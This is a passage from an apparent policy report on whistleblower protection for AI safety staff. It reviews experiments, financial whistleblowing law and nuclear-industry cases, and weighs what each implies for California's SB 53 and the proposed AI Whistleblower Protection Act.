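The table compares three of the rules that Mechtenberg and colleagues tested. With no protection, employers could dismiss anyone. Under report-based protection, which the researchers meant to resemble laws that require only a reasonable belief, employers could not dismiss an employee who had reported, even if the report was unfounded. Under proof-based protection, an employee who reported was safe from dismissal only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct.

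| | No protection | Report-based | Proof-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Unproductive employees who made unfounded reports | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Productive employees who reported misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Productive employees who made unfounded reports | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
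| Misconduct by employers with an unproductive employee | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Misconduct by employers with a productive employee | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Without whistleblower protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported, even though each replacement cost them 10 points. They dismissed only 1% of the productive employees who stayed silent.

Report-based protection made honest reports more common, but it also let unproductive employees save their jobs by making unfounded reports, and most did. Many productive employees also made unfounded reports, although they were in little danger of dismissal. Those who always did so were more risk-averse than those who never did, so they may have been reporting as a precaution.

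The employer had misbehaved in 71% of the cases employees reported without protection, but in only 58% of those reported under report-based protection, which is below the two-thirds threshold. Prosecutors responded by trusting reports less. They investigated 65% of the reports made under this protection overall, and 57% in the last ten rounds.

Report-based protection raised the bargaining model's q, the chance of a report, but lowered its p, the chance that a report has consequences. Based on the averages, an employer who misbehaved with an unproductive employee faced about a 75% chance of investigation without protection and 64% with it. For employers with a productive employee, the chance fell from about 66% to 60%, so it is unsurprising that employers did not behave better. Their misconduct appears to have increased when the employee was productive, but the difference was not statistically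 significant.

Proof-based protection kept honest reporting high and made unfounded reports rare. Under this rule, employers with unproductive employees misbehaved about half as often as under report-based protection, but the difference from no protection was not statistically significant. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the rule as policy, partly because real employees could wait years for a court to confirm they were right. The rule would be especially unsuitable for AI safety, because no investigation can confirm a researcher's estimate that a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

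### What self-protective reporting does to leverage

If an employee reports to avoid dismissal, the threat to report is very credible. But the threat gives the employer little reason to behave better, because giving in benefits the employer only if doing so makes a report less likely.

The Hamburg results give a rough measure of that gain. Without protection, an employer who behaved well cut the chance that an unproductive employee would report them by 53 percentage points, from 76% to 23%. Under report-based protection, good behaviour cut it by only 16 points, because most of these employees reported even when the employer behaved well. For productive employees, the reduction was about 50 points both without protection and under report-based protection. Under proof-based protection, the reduction was more than 70 points for both kinds of employee.

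A safety researcher who expects to lose their job in a reorganisation is in a similar position to the unproductive employee. If executives think the researcher will report to the state even if they delay the launch, the threat of a report gives them no reason to delay it. Executives may also wrongly believe this about a researcher. The threat should therefore work better for researchers with secure jobs than for those management already wants to dismiss.

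The game probably exaggerates this problem for laws such as SB 53. Employees who reported in the game could not be dismissed, whereas a California company can still dismiss a researcher who reports if it proves that it would have done so anyway. The game's prosecutor learned only that someone had reported, but a researcher can send the Attorney General test results. Safety staff also raise dangers with supervisors as part of their work, so few of them would need to invent a danger to gain protection.

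### Protection when every report has consequences

*The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025) describes a 2016 experiment with 147 students, also in Hamburg. The game had no prosecutor, and every report automatically led to an investigation. A manager could embezzle 50 points, which cost a third participant 90 points. If the employee reported it, the manager paid a 60-point fine and 10 points for the investigation.

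The manager and employee then played a second game that measured trust. The manager could send the employee up to 60 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the employee chose how much to return. The manager could instead take up to 30 points from the employee. Immunity stopped managers from taking points from an employee who had reported. Anonymity hid the report from the manager until the trust game was over.

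| | No protection | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who reported embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees who made unfounded reports | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Managers who sent points to the employee | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

Unfounded reports increased here too, but this time managers behaved much better, probably because no prosecutor could start ignoring reports. The two experiments support the view that protection complements regulation. Protection deterred misconduct when a report was certain to have consequences, but not when an official had to decide whether to act. The comparison is imperfect, because the games differed in other ways and the participants in Wallmeier and Promann's experiment always played without immunity first. Some managers may have learned that embezzlement was unprofitable.

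When employees already had anonymity, adding immunity halved the share of managers who trusted them enough to send points. Wallmeier and Promann suggest that managers treated unreported embezzlement as a sign of loyalty. With both protections, managers rarely embezzled and employees reported every case, so no employee could show loyalty by keeping quiet. The managers were probably wrong to rely on this sign, since employees who kept quiet did not return more points.

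The experiment gives some support to the worry that executives will stop confiding in safety staff who can report them safely. But only 19 managers played the version with anonymity, and immunity alone had no clear effect on trust.

### How colleagues treat people who report

A ban on retaliation restrains employers much more than colleagues. Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody likes a rat*, tested how groups treat members who report each other, using 192 students in societies of 12. The computer divided each society into groups of up to three. In every round, participants saw their true earnings, which were a random number of points, and could claim more. The other group members saw any lie. If anyone reported it, everyone in the group who had lied lost three times the amount they had added. Reporters received no reward.

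After every third round, the computer removed one member from each full group. In half of the societies, it assigned these people to groups at random. In the other half, a newcomer could join a group only if all its remaining members agreed, and they could see whether the newcomer had reported anyone. Anyone no group accepted earned nothing for the next three rounds.

When the computer assigned members at random, participants who saw a lie reported it 32% of the time, and 56% of lies led to a penalty. When groups chose their members, the figures fell to 17% and 24%. Lying was already more common in these societies during the first three rounds, before anyone had voted. Participants seem to have expected groups to reject people who reported.

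In Reuben and Stephenson's experiment, group members voted to reject 70% of candidates who had reported someone, compared with 48% of those who had not. Even participants who had never lied were more likely to reject a reporter. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest people may want to keep the option of lying later. Members rejected candidates with suspiciously high earnings least often, at 30%.

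A researcher who reports an AI company may likewise find that other teams don't want to hire them. But the lies in this game harmed nobody, so reporting them did not protect anyone. Colleagues, particularly those on a safety team, may be more welcoming to someone who tried to prevent a disaster.

### Rewards and public approval

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) studied misconduct that did harm outsiders. Their 471 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played either members of the public or staff of a firm with one manager and two employees. After some team-building tasks, the manager could break the law and, at the public's expense, double a fund that the firm's members shared. Reporting this cost an employee $2.50.

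The experimenters varied three conditions. Some employees received $5 for reporting. Some knew that members of the public could send them a smiling or frowning face. In some sessions, members of the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost them money.

| Employees willing to report | Public unaware of the harm | Public aware of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no messages | 19% | 23% |
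| Reward, no messages | 59% | 21% |
| No reward, messages | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and messages | 40% | 57% |

Rewards made employees much more willing to report in three of the four comparisons. The possibility of public judgment tended to discourage reporting when the public didn't know about the harm. When the public did know, the possibility of judgment encouraged reporting, but only if employees also received a reward. Employees had little reason to fear disapproval, since 63% of members of the public sent whistleblowers a smile and only 4% sent a frown.

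Neither SB 53 nor the AWPA offers rewards, so the low figures without rewards are more relevant to AI safety staff. The public also usually can't see the danger from an unreleased model, and public judgment discouraged reports when harm was hidden in this way. A confidential channel to the state may therefore help. Butler and colleagues could not establish whether any of this changed managers' conduct, because only about 8% of their 103 managers broke the law.

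In another experiment, Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that prosocial rewards, which offer the whistleblower less personal gain, made people more willing to report and motivated them at least as much as cash did. That may matter for employees who joined a company to make AI safer. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report on their colleagues' attendance. He found that payment could even discourage reporting, because people were morally averse to being paid for harming others.

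### From students to AI safety staff

The laboratory games can show that a rule changed behaviour, but the change may be much larger or smaller in an AI company. The students risked a few euros or dollars, and most of them faced a new group in the next round. A safety researcher may risk unvested equity and a career in a small industry where people remember who reported whom. Some risks are too severe for any laboratory to reproduce. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 13% of the whistleblowers it studied had received death threats.

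The employees in these games also knew for certain whether the manager had misbehaved. AI safety staff often have to judge an uncertain danger, and two honest researchers can disagree about the same test results. Even if nobody reported out of self-interest, officials would receive some warnings about models that turn out to be harmless, and they could lose confidence in reports as a result, much as the prosecutors in Hamburg did.

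Loyalty to a mission could make staff more or less likely to report. Someone who took the job to prevent a catastrophe might report even without legal protection, in which case the law would change little. Another researcher might stay silent because they believe that their employer's competitors are less careful and would benefit from a scandal.

The games also left out bargaining. Employees could report a manager but could not first ask for something, such as a delay, and managers could not offer a compromise. The effect of protection on misconduct is therefore only indirect evidence about employees' leverage. A more direct test would let employees request a costly safety check before deciding whether to report, and measure whether managers agree more often when employees are protected.

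## What studies of financial whistleblowing show

Financial whistleblowers risk their careers, far more than the few euros that players risked in the laboratory games. Since 2002, employees of listed American companies have filed well over a thousand retaliation complaints with the federal government, and accounting researchers have studied how the companies behaved afterwards. This evidence exists because of two federal laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, bans retaliation against whistleblowers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, added rewards for them.

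### Protection under Sarbanes-Oxley

Trevor Murray sued UBS under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Section 806 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule or of federal law on shareholder fraud. They may report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation complaints, publishes the full text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

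An employee has 180 days after the retaliation, or after learning of it, to complain to OSHA. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would use largely the same procedure from that point, including temporary reinstatement and the right to a federal jury trial if the Labor Department takes more than 180 days. Either side can challenge OSHA's findings at a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge in the department, and later appeal to a review board and a federal court. Employees who win are reinstated and receive back pay with interest and their legal costs. Companies cannot use an employment contract to force these disputes into arbitration.

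### Rewards and gag clauses under Dodd-Frank

Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. It also lets them sue over retaliation in federal court, for double back pay, without going to the Labor Department first.

These benefits depend on whom the employee tells. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC (U.S. Code, 2010). Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior management, and the company fired him before he contacted the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not protect him. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect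 employees who report internally, but Somers had missed its deadline for filing a complaint.

Because of the ruling, Dodd-Frank gives employees little leverage inside a company. An employee who wants its protection has to go to the SEC before raising a concern with management, and by then the company can no longer prevent a report by making a concession. SB 53 and the AWPA avoid this problem because they protect reports to supervisors.

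The SEC also adopted Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation. *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, the rule's text in the eCFR, specifically includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The rule applies to both private and listed companies, and whistleblowers relied on it in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff can speak to them without asking the company's lawyers.

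*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, suggests that such limits on secrecy lead to more whistleblowing about workplace safety. Workplaces in states that had narrowed what nondisclosure agreements can cover had significantly more inspections prompted by whistleblowers, and more reported violations, than workplaces in other states. The effect was larger in industries that use these agreements heavily.

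### How often employees win

Advocates had high hopes for section 806, which Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, called "the promised land". Moberly (2007, *Unfulfilled Expectations*) examined every Labor Department decision on complaints from roughly the first three years, more than 700 decisions, and found that employees nearly always lost. The Center for Public Integrity (2011), a nonprofit news organisation, later obtained figures from the department that were even worse for employees.

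| | Employee wins | Cases decided | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, complaints filed from August 2002 to July 2005 | 13 | 361 | 3.6% |
| Administrative law judges, to June 2006 | 6 | 93 | 6.5% |
| OSHA, 2002 to May 2011 | 21 | 1,232 | 1.7% |

The last row includes the cases in the first row. Subtracting them suggests that employees won only about eight of the roughly 870 cases OSHA decided later.

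Most of the early complaints failed before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. Moberly found that OSHA rejected about two-thirds of its cases, and judges rejected nearly all of theirs, because the employee had missed the deadline, which was then only 90 days, or fell outside the law's definitions. Some employees fell outside them because they worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, and others because the fraud they reported did not specifically concern securities. In the very few cases where judges considered why the company had punished the employee, the employee won 56% of the time. OSHA found for the employee in only 11% of the cases where it considered that question, and Moberly argues that it often misapplied the burden of proof.

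SB 53 could produce similar results. Its contributing-factor test favours employees, but a company can first argue that the person was not a covered employee or that the reported danger did not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. If courts read those definitions as strictly as the Labor Department read section 806, few employees will benefit from the test.

Employees settled 12% of the complaints that Moberly studied at OSHA and 18% of the cases before judges. Counting every settlement as a success raises employees' success rate at OSHA to about 14%. But a company may settle because the employee has a strong case or because settling costs less than paying lawyers. The Labor Department refused to release the settlement amounts, which might have helped distinguish the two.

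The law has also improved for employees since then. Gitau and colleagues report that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases on narrow readings of the law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. In 2010, Congress extended section 806 to such subsidiaries and doubled the filing deadline to 180 days. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the section also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. The early win rates therefore probably understate an employee's chances today.

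The AWPA would use the whistleblower procedure for airline workers, who did better than financial whistleblowers. Moberly reports that airline workers won 19 of the 194 cases that OSHA decided in fiscal years 2003 to 2005, or 9.8%. AI staff may not do as well, because the AWPA includes the procedure but not detailed safety rules like the airline industry's.

Murray's case shows how long even a strong claim can take. UBS fired him in 2012. After the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that he did not have to prove retaliatory intent, the case returned to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which threw out the jury's verdict again in February 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the decision released UBS from paying $903,300 to Murray and $1.77 million for legal bills. In November 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear another appeal, according to Claims Journal's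 *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025), which left Murray without an enforceable award 13 years after he was fired.

The second reversal concerned what counts as a contributing factor. The trial judge had told jurors that whistleblowing qualified if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. The Second Circuit considered this too loose, because jurors could have relied on what whistleblowing usually does instead of what it did in this case. Judge Michael Park wrote that whistleblowing must actually cause or help cause the dismissal, and that "it is not enough merely to influence the termination". Influencing a decision is hard to distinguish from helping to cause it, and if Congress passes the AWPA, companies will probably cite the ruling in cases under that law. California courts don't have to follow the ruling when they interpret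 SB 53.

### What companies do after a complaint

Although companies had little reason to fear losing in court under section 806, *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that they did not ignore it. Jaron Wilde, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, identified 317 large listed companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA between 2003 and 2010. He compared their accounts with those of similar companies with no known complaint. After a complaint, the accused companies misreported their finances significantly less and became less aggressive in avoiding tax. The difference lasted at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

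OSHA dismissed the vast majority of the complaints it decided in those years, so most of the companies probably changed their behaviour without losing a case. Wilde's explanation, in a university news release on Newswise, is that a complaint "puts management on notice that a whistleblower has come forward" and that regulators may look more closely. On this account, the company responds to the SEC, and the employee matters mainly because they can give the SEC information. This supports the view that whistleblower protection complements regulation.

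The study has some weaknesses as evidence of cause and effect. Employees may be most likely to complain when a company's accounting is unusually aggressive, and unusual behaviour often becomes more ordinary without outside pressure. A company might also have replaced its finance chief or auditor around the time of the complaint. On the other hand, POGO, a government watchdog group, notes that the study left out whistleblowing that did not lead to an OSHA complaint. Some of the comparison companies may therefore have been responding to whistleblowers too, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

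Every complaint in Wilde's sample also came from someone who said the company had already retaliated. The study shows that a company may behave better after a dispute becomes official, but by then the complainant may have lost their job. It does not show that employees won more arguments while they still worked there.

Berger and Lee (2022) come closer to the bargaining question because they studied how companies respond when whistleblowing becomes more likely. Dodd-Frank's whistleblower rewards took effect nationwide at once, but some companies already faced comparable laws. Berger and Lee compared these companies with ones newly exposed to the risk and found that accounting fraud fell in the newly exposed group, so the law could affect companies even when nobody reported them.

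This study is the best evidence from finance that the possibility of being reported can change a company's conduct. But the change in the law combined protection for whistleblowers with large rewards and an agency that could impose heavy fines, so the study cannot show what a ban on retaliation would achieve on its own. AI safety staff have neither such rewards nor a comparable federal agency to report to.

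*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a post by researchers who studied the same reform, also tests an objection to it. Companies had lobbied against the rewards, arguing that employees would bypass internal compliance systems. The researchers found that these companies had significantly weaker systems than companies that did not lobby, with less emphasis on employee reporting and reporting channels that were less independent. American share prices also rose relative to Canadian and global benchmarks around the events that led to the programme, which suggests that investors expected it to do more good than harm.

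Whistleblowers also seem to make enforcement more severe. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes research by accounting professor Andy Call and colleagues on financial misconduct cases. The estimated penalty for a company was $8.7 million without a whistleblower and $30.5 million with one. Prison sentences for employees were 22.5 months without a whistleblower and 41.9 months with one, and regulators began proceedings sooner when there was a whistleblower. The researchers advise caution because a few huge cases skew the figures. Whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would explain part of the difference.

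In the bargaining model, these results would mean a report raises both p, the chance of consequences, and L, the company's loss. The prison sentences also give managers a personal reason to listen. SB 53's penalties fall on the company, so an executive who ignores a safety researcher faces much less personal risk than one who ignores an accountant.

### What reporting costs the employee

Employees expose a substantial share of corporate fraud, and many of them suffer for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, resigned under pressure or lost significant responsibilities.

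Much of this happened before section 806 existed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the law works. It may also overstate the harm whistleblowers usually face, since employees who suffer are more likely to sue or talk to reporters. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos point out in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that there had been no large-sample evidence on what happens to whistleblowers, despite widespread concern about it.

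Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether the cost of losing a job deters people from reporting. American states sometimes raise unemployment benefits sharply, which makes losing a job less costly without changing any whistleblower law. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not all baseless. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls.

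This finding is encouraging after the Hamburg experiment, in which protection led to many unfounded reports. Unemployment benefits reduce the cost of dismissal for honest and dishonest employees alike, but unlike the protection in the experiment, they don't let anyone keep a job by making a complaint. The finding also supports the model's assumption that people are more likely to report when c, the cost of reporting, is lower. But a higher unemployment benefit would matter little to an AI researcher with millions of dollars in unvested equity, so a law would have to protect much more than wages to have a similar effect.

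More reports and more penalties don't necessarily mean that companies became safer. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* examines safety directly and reaches the conclusion in its title. But workers have an obvious reason to complain about machinery that may injure them, and their employer pays for some of the injuries. Safety staff at an AI company usually want to prevent harm to outsiders, for which the company may never pay.

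Rewards can offset what employees lose by reporting. Among the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 41% of the health care cases but 14% of the cases in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, so their employees can sue under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue for fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines court decisions that made these lawsuits more financially rewarding. Employees then filed more of them, and the government joined a larger percentage, which suggests that the extra money did not just attract weak cases.

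A reward programme for AI safety would need a source of money, and there would be no fine to fund a reward when a danger breaks no law. Even for a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, a reward of 30% of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, which is less than many engineers at frontier AI companies earn in a year.

### Reports that stay inside the company

Most safety staff would rather persuade their managers than report them, so evidence on internal channels is relevant here. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied employee hotlines and how actively companies used them in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and less costly lawsuits. A large number of complaints may therefore mean that employees trust the system, even when it looks like a sign of trouble.

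Internal reporting may have helped these companies fix problems before regulators or injured people found them. But well-run companies may also receive more reports and commit fewer offences, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations. It also does not isolate the effect of legal protection, since a company can run a good hotline without being legally required to.

For SB 53, the result suggests that the anonymous channel could improve decisions if managers use it to find problems. It also gives directors reason to worry when a large developer's quarterly summary contains no reports. An empty summary might mean that nothing is wrong, or that covered employees expect the company to identify them if they report.

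### How far finance resembles AI

Finance has detailed rules, a well-funded regulator and measurable losses. An accountant who thinks the company recorded a sale too early can cite the relevant standard, and an SEC investigator can check the contract. If the accountant is right, the company may have to correct its accounts, and shareholders can estimate what the error cost them. A tester who thinks an AI model gives too much help with biology has no comparable standard to cite. An investigator would have to judge how capable the model is, how well its safeguards work and who might misuse it, all before any harm had occurred.

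If Wilde is right that companies improve because they expect closer attention from regulators, his results may not carry over to an industry whose regulators have few powers. The workplace studies are closer to AI safety in that they deal with physical danger, but those workplaces were also subject to federal safety standards and inspectors who could impose penalties. None of these field studies tests whether a ban on retaliation changes a company's conduct when that conduct is legal.

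The evidence is therefore most relevant to reports of a skipped test or a false public statement, which SB 53 has made illegal for large developers. It is much less relevant to reports about a frightening model that the company can legally release.

Safety staff might have more influence than employees in finance in one respect, because few outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model. Auditors, journalists, short sellers and industry regulators all look for accounting fraud, and Dyck and colleagues found that people other than employees exposed most of it. A safety researcher may be the only person who could tell the government about a danger, so officials could learn more from a single report than they would from a finance employee's.

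### When an AI company goes public

Section 806 already covers American AI staff at listed companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. It may not help Google DeepMind's researchers in London, because in the years Moberly studied, administrative law judges consistently rejected claims from people who worked abroad.

Anthropic has filed to go public, but filing alone does not bring a company under section 806. According to the text OSHA publishes, the company must have registered a class of securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act or be required to file reports under section 15(d). That normally happens around the time public trading begins. A researcher fired over a draft prospectus before then would have to rely mainly on state law.

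The researcher could also use Dodd-Frank if they had already contacted the SEC. Private companies can also defraud investors, so the SEC's rewards and Rule 21F-17 apply to reports about them. When a company goes public, its employees mainly gain federal protection for raising a suspected fraud internally.

In the earlier example, an engineer knows that one safety test never finished, although the company says it completed them all. If the company is newly listed and makes that claim in its annual report, section 806 protects the engineer's email to a supervisor, as long as the engineer reasonably believes that the company is deceiving shareholders or breaking an SEC rule.

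The false statement generally has to be important to investors. A false statement about a missing test for dangerous capabilities might qualify, especially if customers choose the company for its reputation for safety or if an accident could lead to enormous lawsuits, but one about an unfinished test of a minor feature probably would not. The engineer should identify the statement and explain why it would mislead investors, since Moberly found that the Labor Department required whistleblowers to be extraordinarily specific. The company's lawyers could much more easily dismiss an email that only calls the testing "reckless".

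Section 1102.5 already protects such an email in California. Section 806 would also let staff take a case to a federal jury, which the company could not block with an arbitration clause, and it would protect staff in states with weaker laws. Under *Lawson*, it may protect some employees of the company's contractors, including paid outside evaluators. But it would mainly protect them from their own employer, and would not clearly stop the AI company from ending an evaluator's access to its models.

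A public company can avoid much of this exposure by describing its risks honestly. If it states in its annual report that its models may help people make weapons and that its safeguards may fail, a tester who considers the next release far too dangerous may have no fraud to report. The company can also respond to the engineer's email by correcting the annual report, which costs far less than delaying the model.

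Even so, a written warning could be hard for top executives to ignore. Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's annual and quarterly reports. If safety staff have told them that a statement about testing in a report is false, certifying that report exposes them to personal liability. They may decide that finishing the test is easier than explaining to investors why the company skipped it, particularly if the company has built its reputation on safety.

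## What the nuclear industry's record shows

Nuclear power companies, like AI companies, employ people to find faults that could harm the public, and one report from them can delay a very expensive project. But American nuclear workers can also take a concern to a regulator with the power to shut their employer down. If whistleblower protection complements strong regulation, as the bargaining model suggests, nuclear inspectors should have had a lot of leverage.

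### Two punishments for retaliation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects U.S. commercial reactors. If a nuclear company retaliates against a whistleblower, the employee can bring a claim under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, and the NRC can punish the company under a regulation, 10 CFR 50.7.

Section 211, reproduced in full in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, covers employees of licence holders, licence applicants, and their contractors and subcontractors. They may tell their employer about an alleged violation of the nuclear safety laws, refuse to take part in one after pointing out that it is illegal, testify before Congress, or help with enforcement proceedings. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which applies the contributing-factor test and can order reinstatement,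 back pay and damages. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, the employee can go to federal court.

Section 211 also requires the NRC to treat a safety report separately from any retaliation complaint filed by the employee who made it. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because of the complaint. If the employee loses, the NRC may not count the loss as evidence that the plant is safe. This is sensible because an employee who deserved to be fired can still have reported a real hazard.

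Under 10 CFR 50.7, retaliation can be grounds for a civil penalty or for denying, suspending or revoking a licence. The 2011 version of the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Employee protection*) also bans employment agreements that discourage people from giving the NRC information, including settlements of retaliation complaints. The NRC (2007) clarified that it could fine contractors and subcontractors as well as licence holders.

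Section 211 is narrower than SB 53 in one respect: it mainly protects reports of violations and has no separate clause for dangers that break no law. This matters less in a nuclear plant than in an AI company, because the NRC's rules are so detailed that a dangerous fault in a reactor will usually violate one of them.

### Inspectors who did their jobs too well

Quality control inspectors are the nuclear industry's closest match to AI safety staff. Federal regulations require nuclear companies to employ them and to give them enough authority and independence to identify problems. Robert Mackowiak was an inspector at a plant under construction in Richland, Washington. When he found a badly installed part, he had to put a red tag on it and file a report, and work could not resume until the engineering department had resolved the problem. AI safety staff have no comparable legal power to stop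 work.

According to the Ninth Circuit's *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems Inc* (1984), Mackowiak and his wife, both inspectors, met NRC investigators at their home in September 1981 and described quality problems. A company manager later asked an NRC inspector whether Mackowiak was behind the allegations, and the inspector said yes. On the day the NRC discussed the allegations with the company, Mackowiak received a written warning about his "negative and mistrustful attitude toward management". The company laid him off in January 1982, ahead of less senior inspectors, although the warning had called him a good inspector.

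The company argued that the law would force it to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and held that section 211, then numbered 210, protected inspectors' internal complaints. Companies, it said, "may not discharge quality control inspectors because they do their jobs too well". But Mackowiak had also clashed with colleagues and had once red-tagged a tool store without authority, so the court sent the case back for the Labor Department to separate his bad behaviour from his persistence about safety. Executives often describe persistent AI safety researchers as difficult too, and a court would have to make the same distinction in their cases.

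Six months later, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas and its neighbours, reached the opposite conclusion in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Charles Atchison, a weld inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, reported defects in welds outside his assignment, and a later inspection confirmed some of them. He then drafted a report saying that some of the plant owner's inspectors were not properly qualified, and left it on a superior's desk with a note offering to discuss it. Two managers testified that they took the note as an attempt to gain leverage over a promotion. One wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the other fired him.

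Atchison had lied about his qualifications, and the Labor Department's judge thought him a totally unreliable witness. The department still ruled that the company had fired him for filing reports in good faith. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ruling, holding that the law protected only employees who had contact with a government body. The judges reasoned that protecting internal reports would have "limitless" consequences, because every engineer and architect, and eventually every employee, could claim protection for any disagreement about safety.

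A similar worry applies to AI companies, where a large share of technical decisions bear on safety. But the Fifth Circuit's rule gave inspectors a reason to go to the NRC before telling a manager, as the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision later did for finance employees. The judges also relied on a safeguard that AI law lacks. A nuclear company's officers faced penalties for failing to report violations, so an officer who ignored an internal warning ran a personal risk.

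Other courts mostly followed the Ninth Circuit. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Kansas Gas Electric v. Brock* (2020) reports that in 1985 the Tenth Circuit compared a company's quality programme to the "eyes and ears" of the NRC, because inspectors are always on site. Congress settled the matter in 1992 by expressly protecting internal reports. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) explains that the 1992 amendments also extended the deadline for complaints from 30 to 180 days and introduced the contributing-factor test. They also required the department to reinstate employees as soon as one of its judges recommended a ruling in their favour. Before then, one employee had waited almost five years after the judge's recommendation for a final order.

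The eight years of uncertainty hurt people with older claims. In a later Fifth Circuit case, a man named Macktal waited more than a decade for a hearing on his claim against Brown & Root. When the hearing took place in 1996, the judge refused to consider his internal complaints. California could avoid a similar wait by copying section 1102.5's protection for reports that are part of the job into SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause.

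Even the 1992 wording does not protect every argument about safety. Proskauer's *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016) describes how David Sanders, a maintenance manager, objected to the severity level of another team's internal report and later lost his job. The Ninth Circuit, which had sided with Mackowiak, held that expressing disagreement once was not protected activity. AI safety staff spend much of their time on this kind of argument, such as whether a test result shows a high risk or a critical one. They would be better protected if they said what harm the wrong rating could cause, or which published commitment it breaks.

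### George Galatis and the Millstone shutdown

The best-documented case of a nuclear employee's leverage began with a dispute about a cooling pool at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, believed that the company moved far more hot fuel into the pool than its licence allowed when it refuelled the Unit 1 reactor. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*, he alleged that Northeast had been moving all 580 fuel assemblies there for 20 years, although the pool was authorised to hold only a third as many.

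Galatis tried to settle the matter inside the company. In January 1993 he pushed for a meeting with Northeast's director of nuclear licensing and asked for an outside consultant, according to TIME's 1996 article *Nuclear Warriors*. By October he was writing to the head of the nuclear group. DeBarba, an executive, told TIME that Galatis's calculations were too conservative and that there would be plenty of time to correct any problem. He called the dispute "legitimate professional differences of opinion". DeBarba eventually set up a task force on the pool but left out Galatis and an ally. TIME reported that the task force found six serious problems, most of which Galatis had already raised.

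An employee concerned about spent fuel at the company made the kind of threat that the bargaining model describes, according to an NRC document with the employee's name removed. The employee wrote to DeBarba that they might "take definitive action, possibly with the NRC". The document also mentions that an independent review team might satisfy the employee. DeBarba did not respond, and the employee later took the concerns to the NRC.

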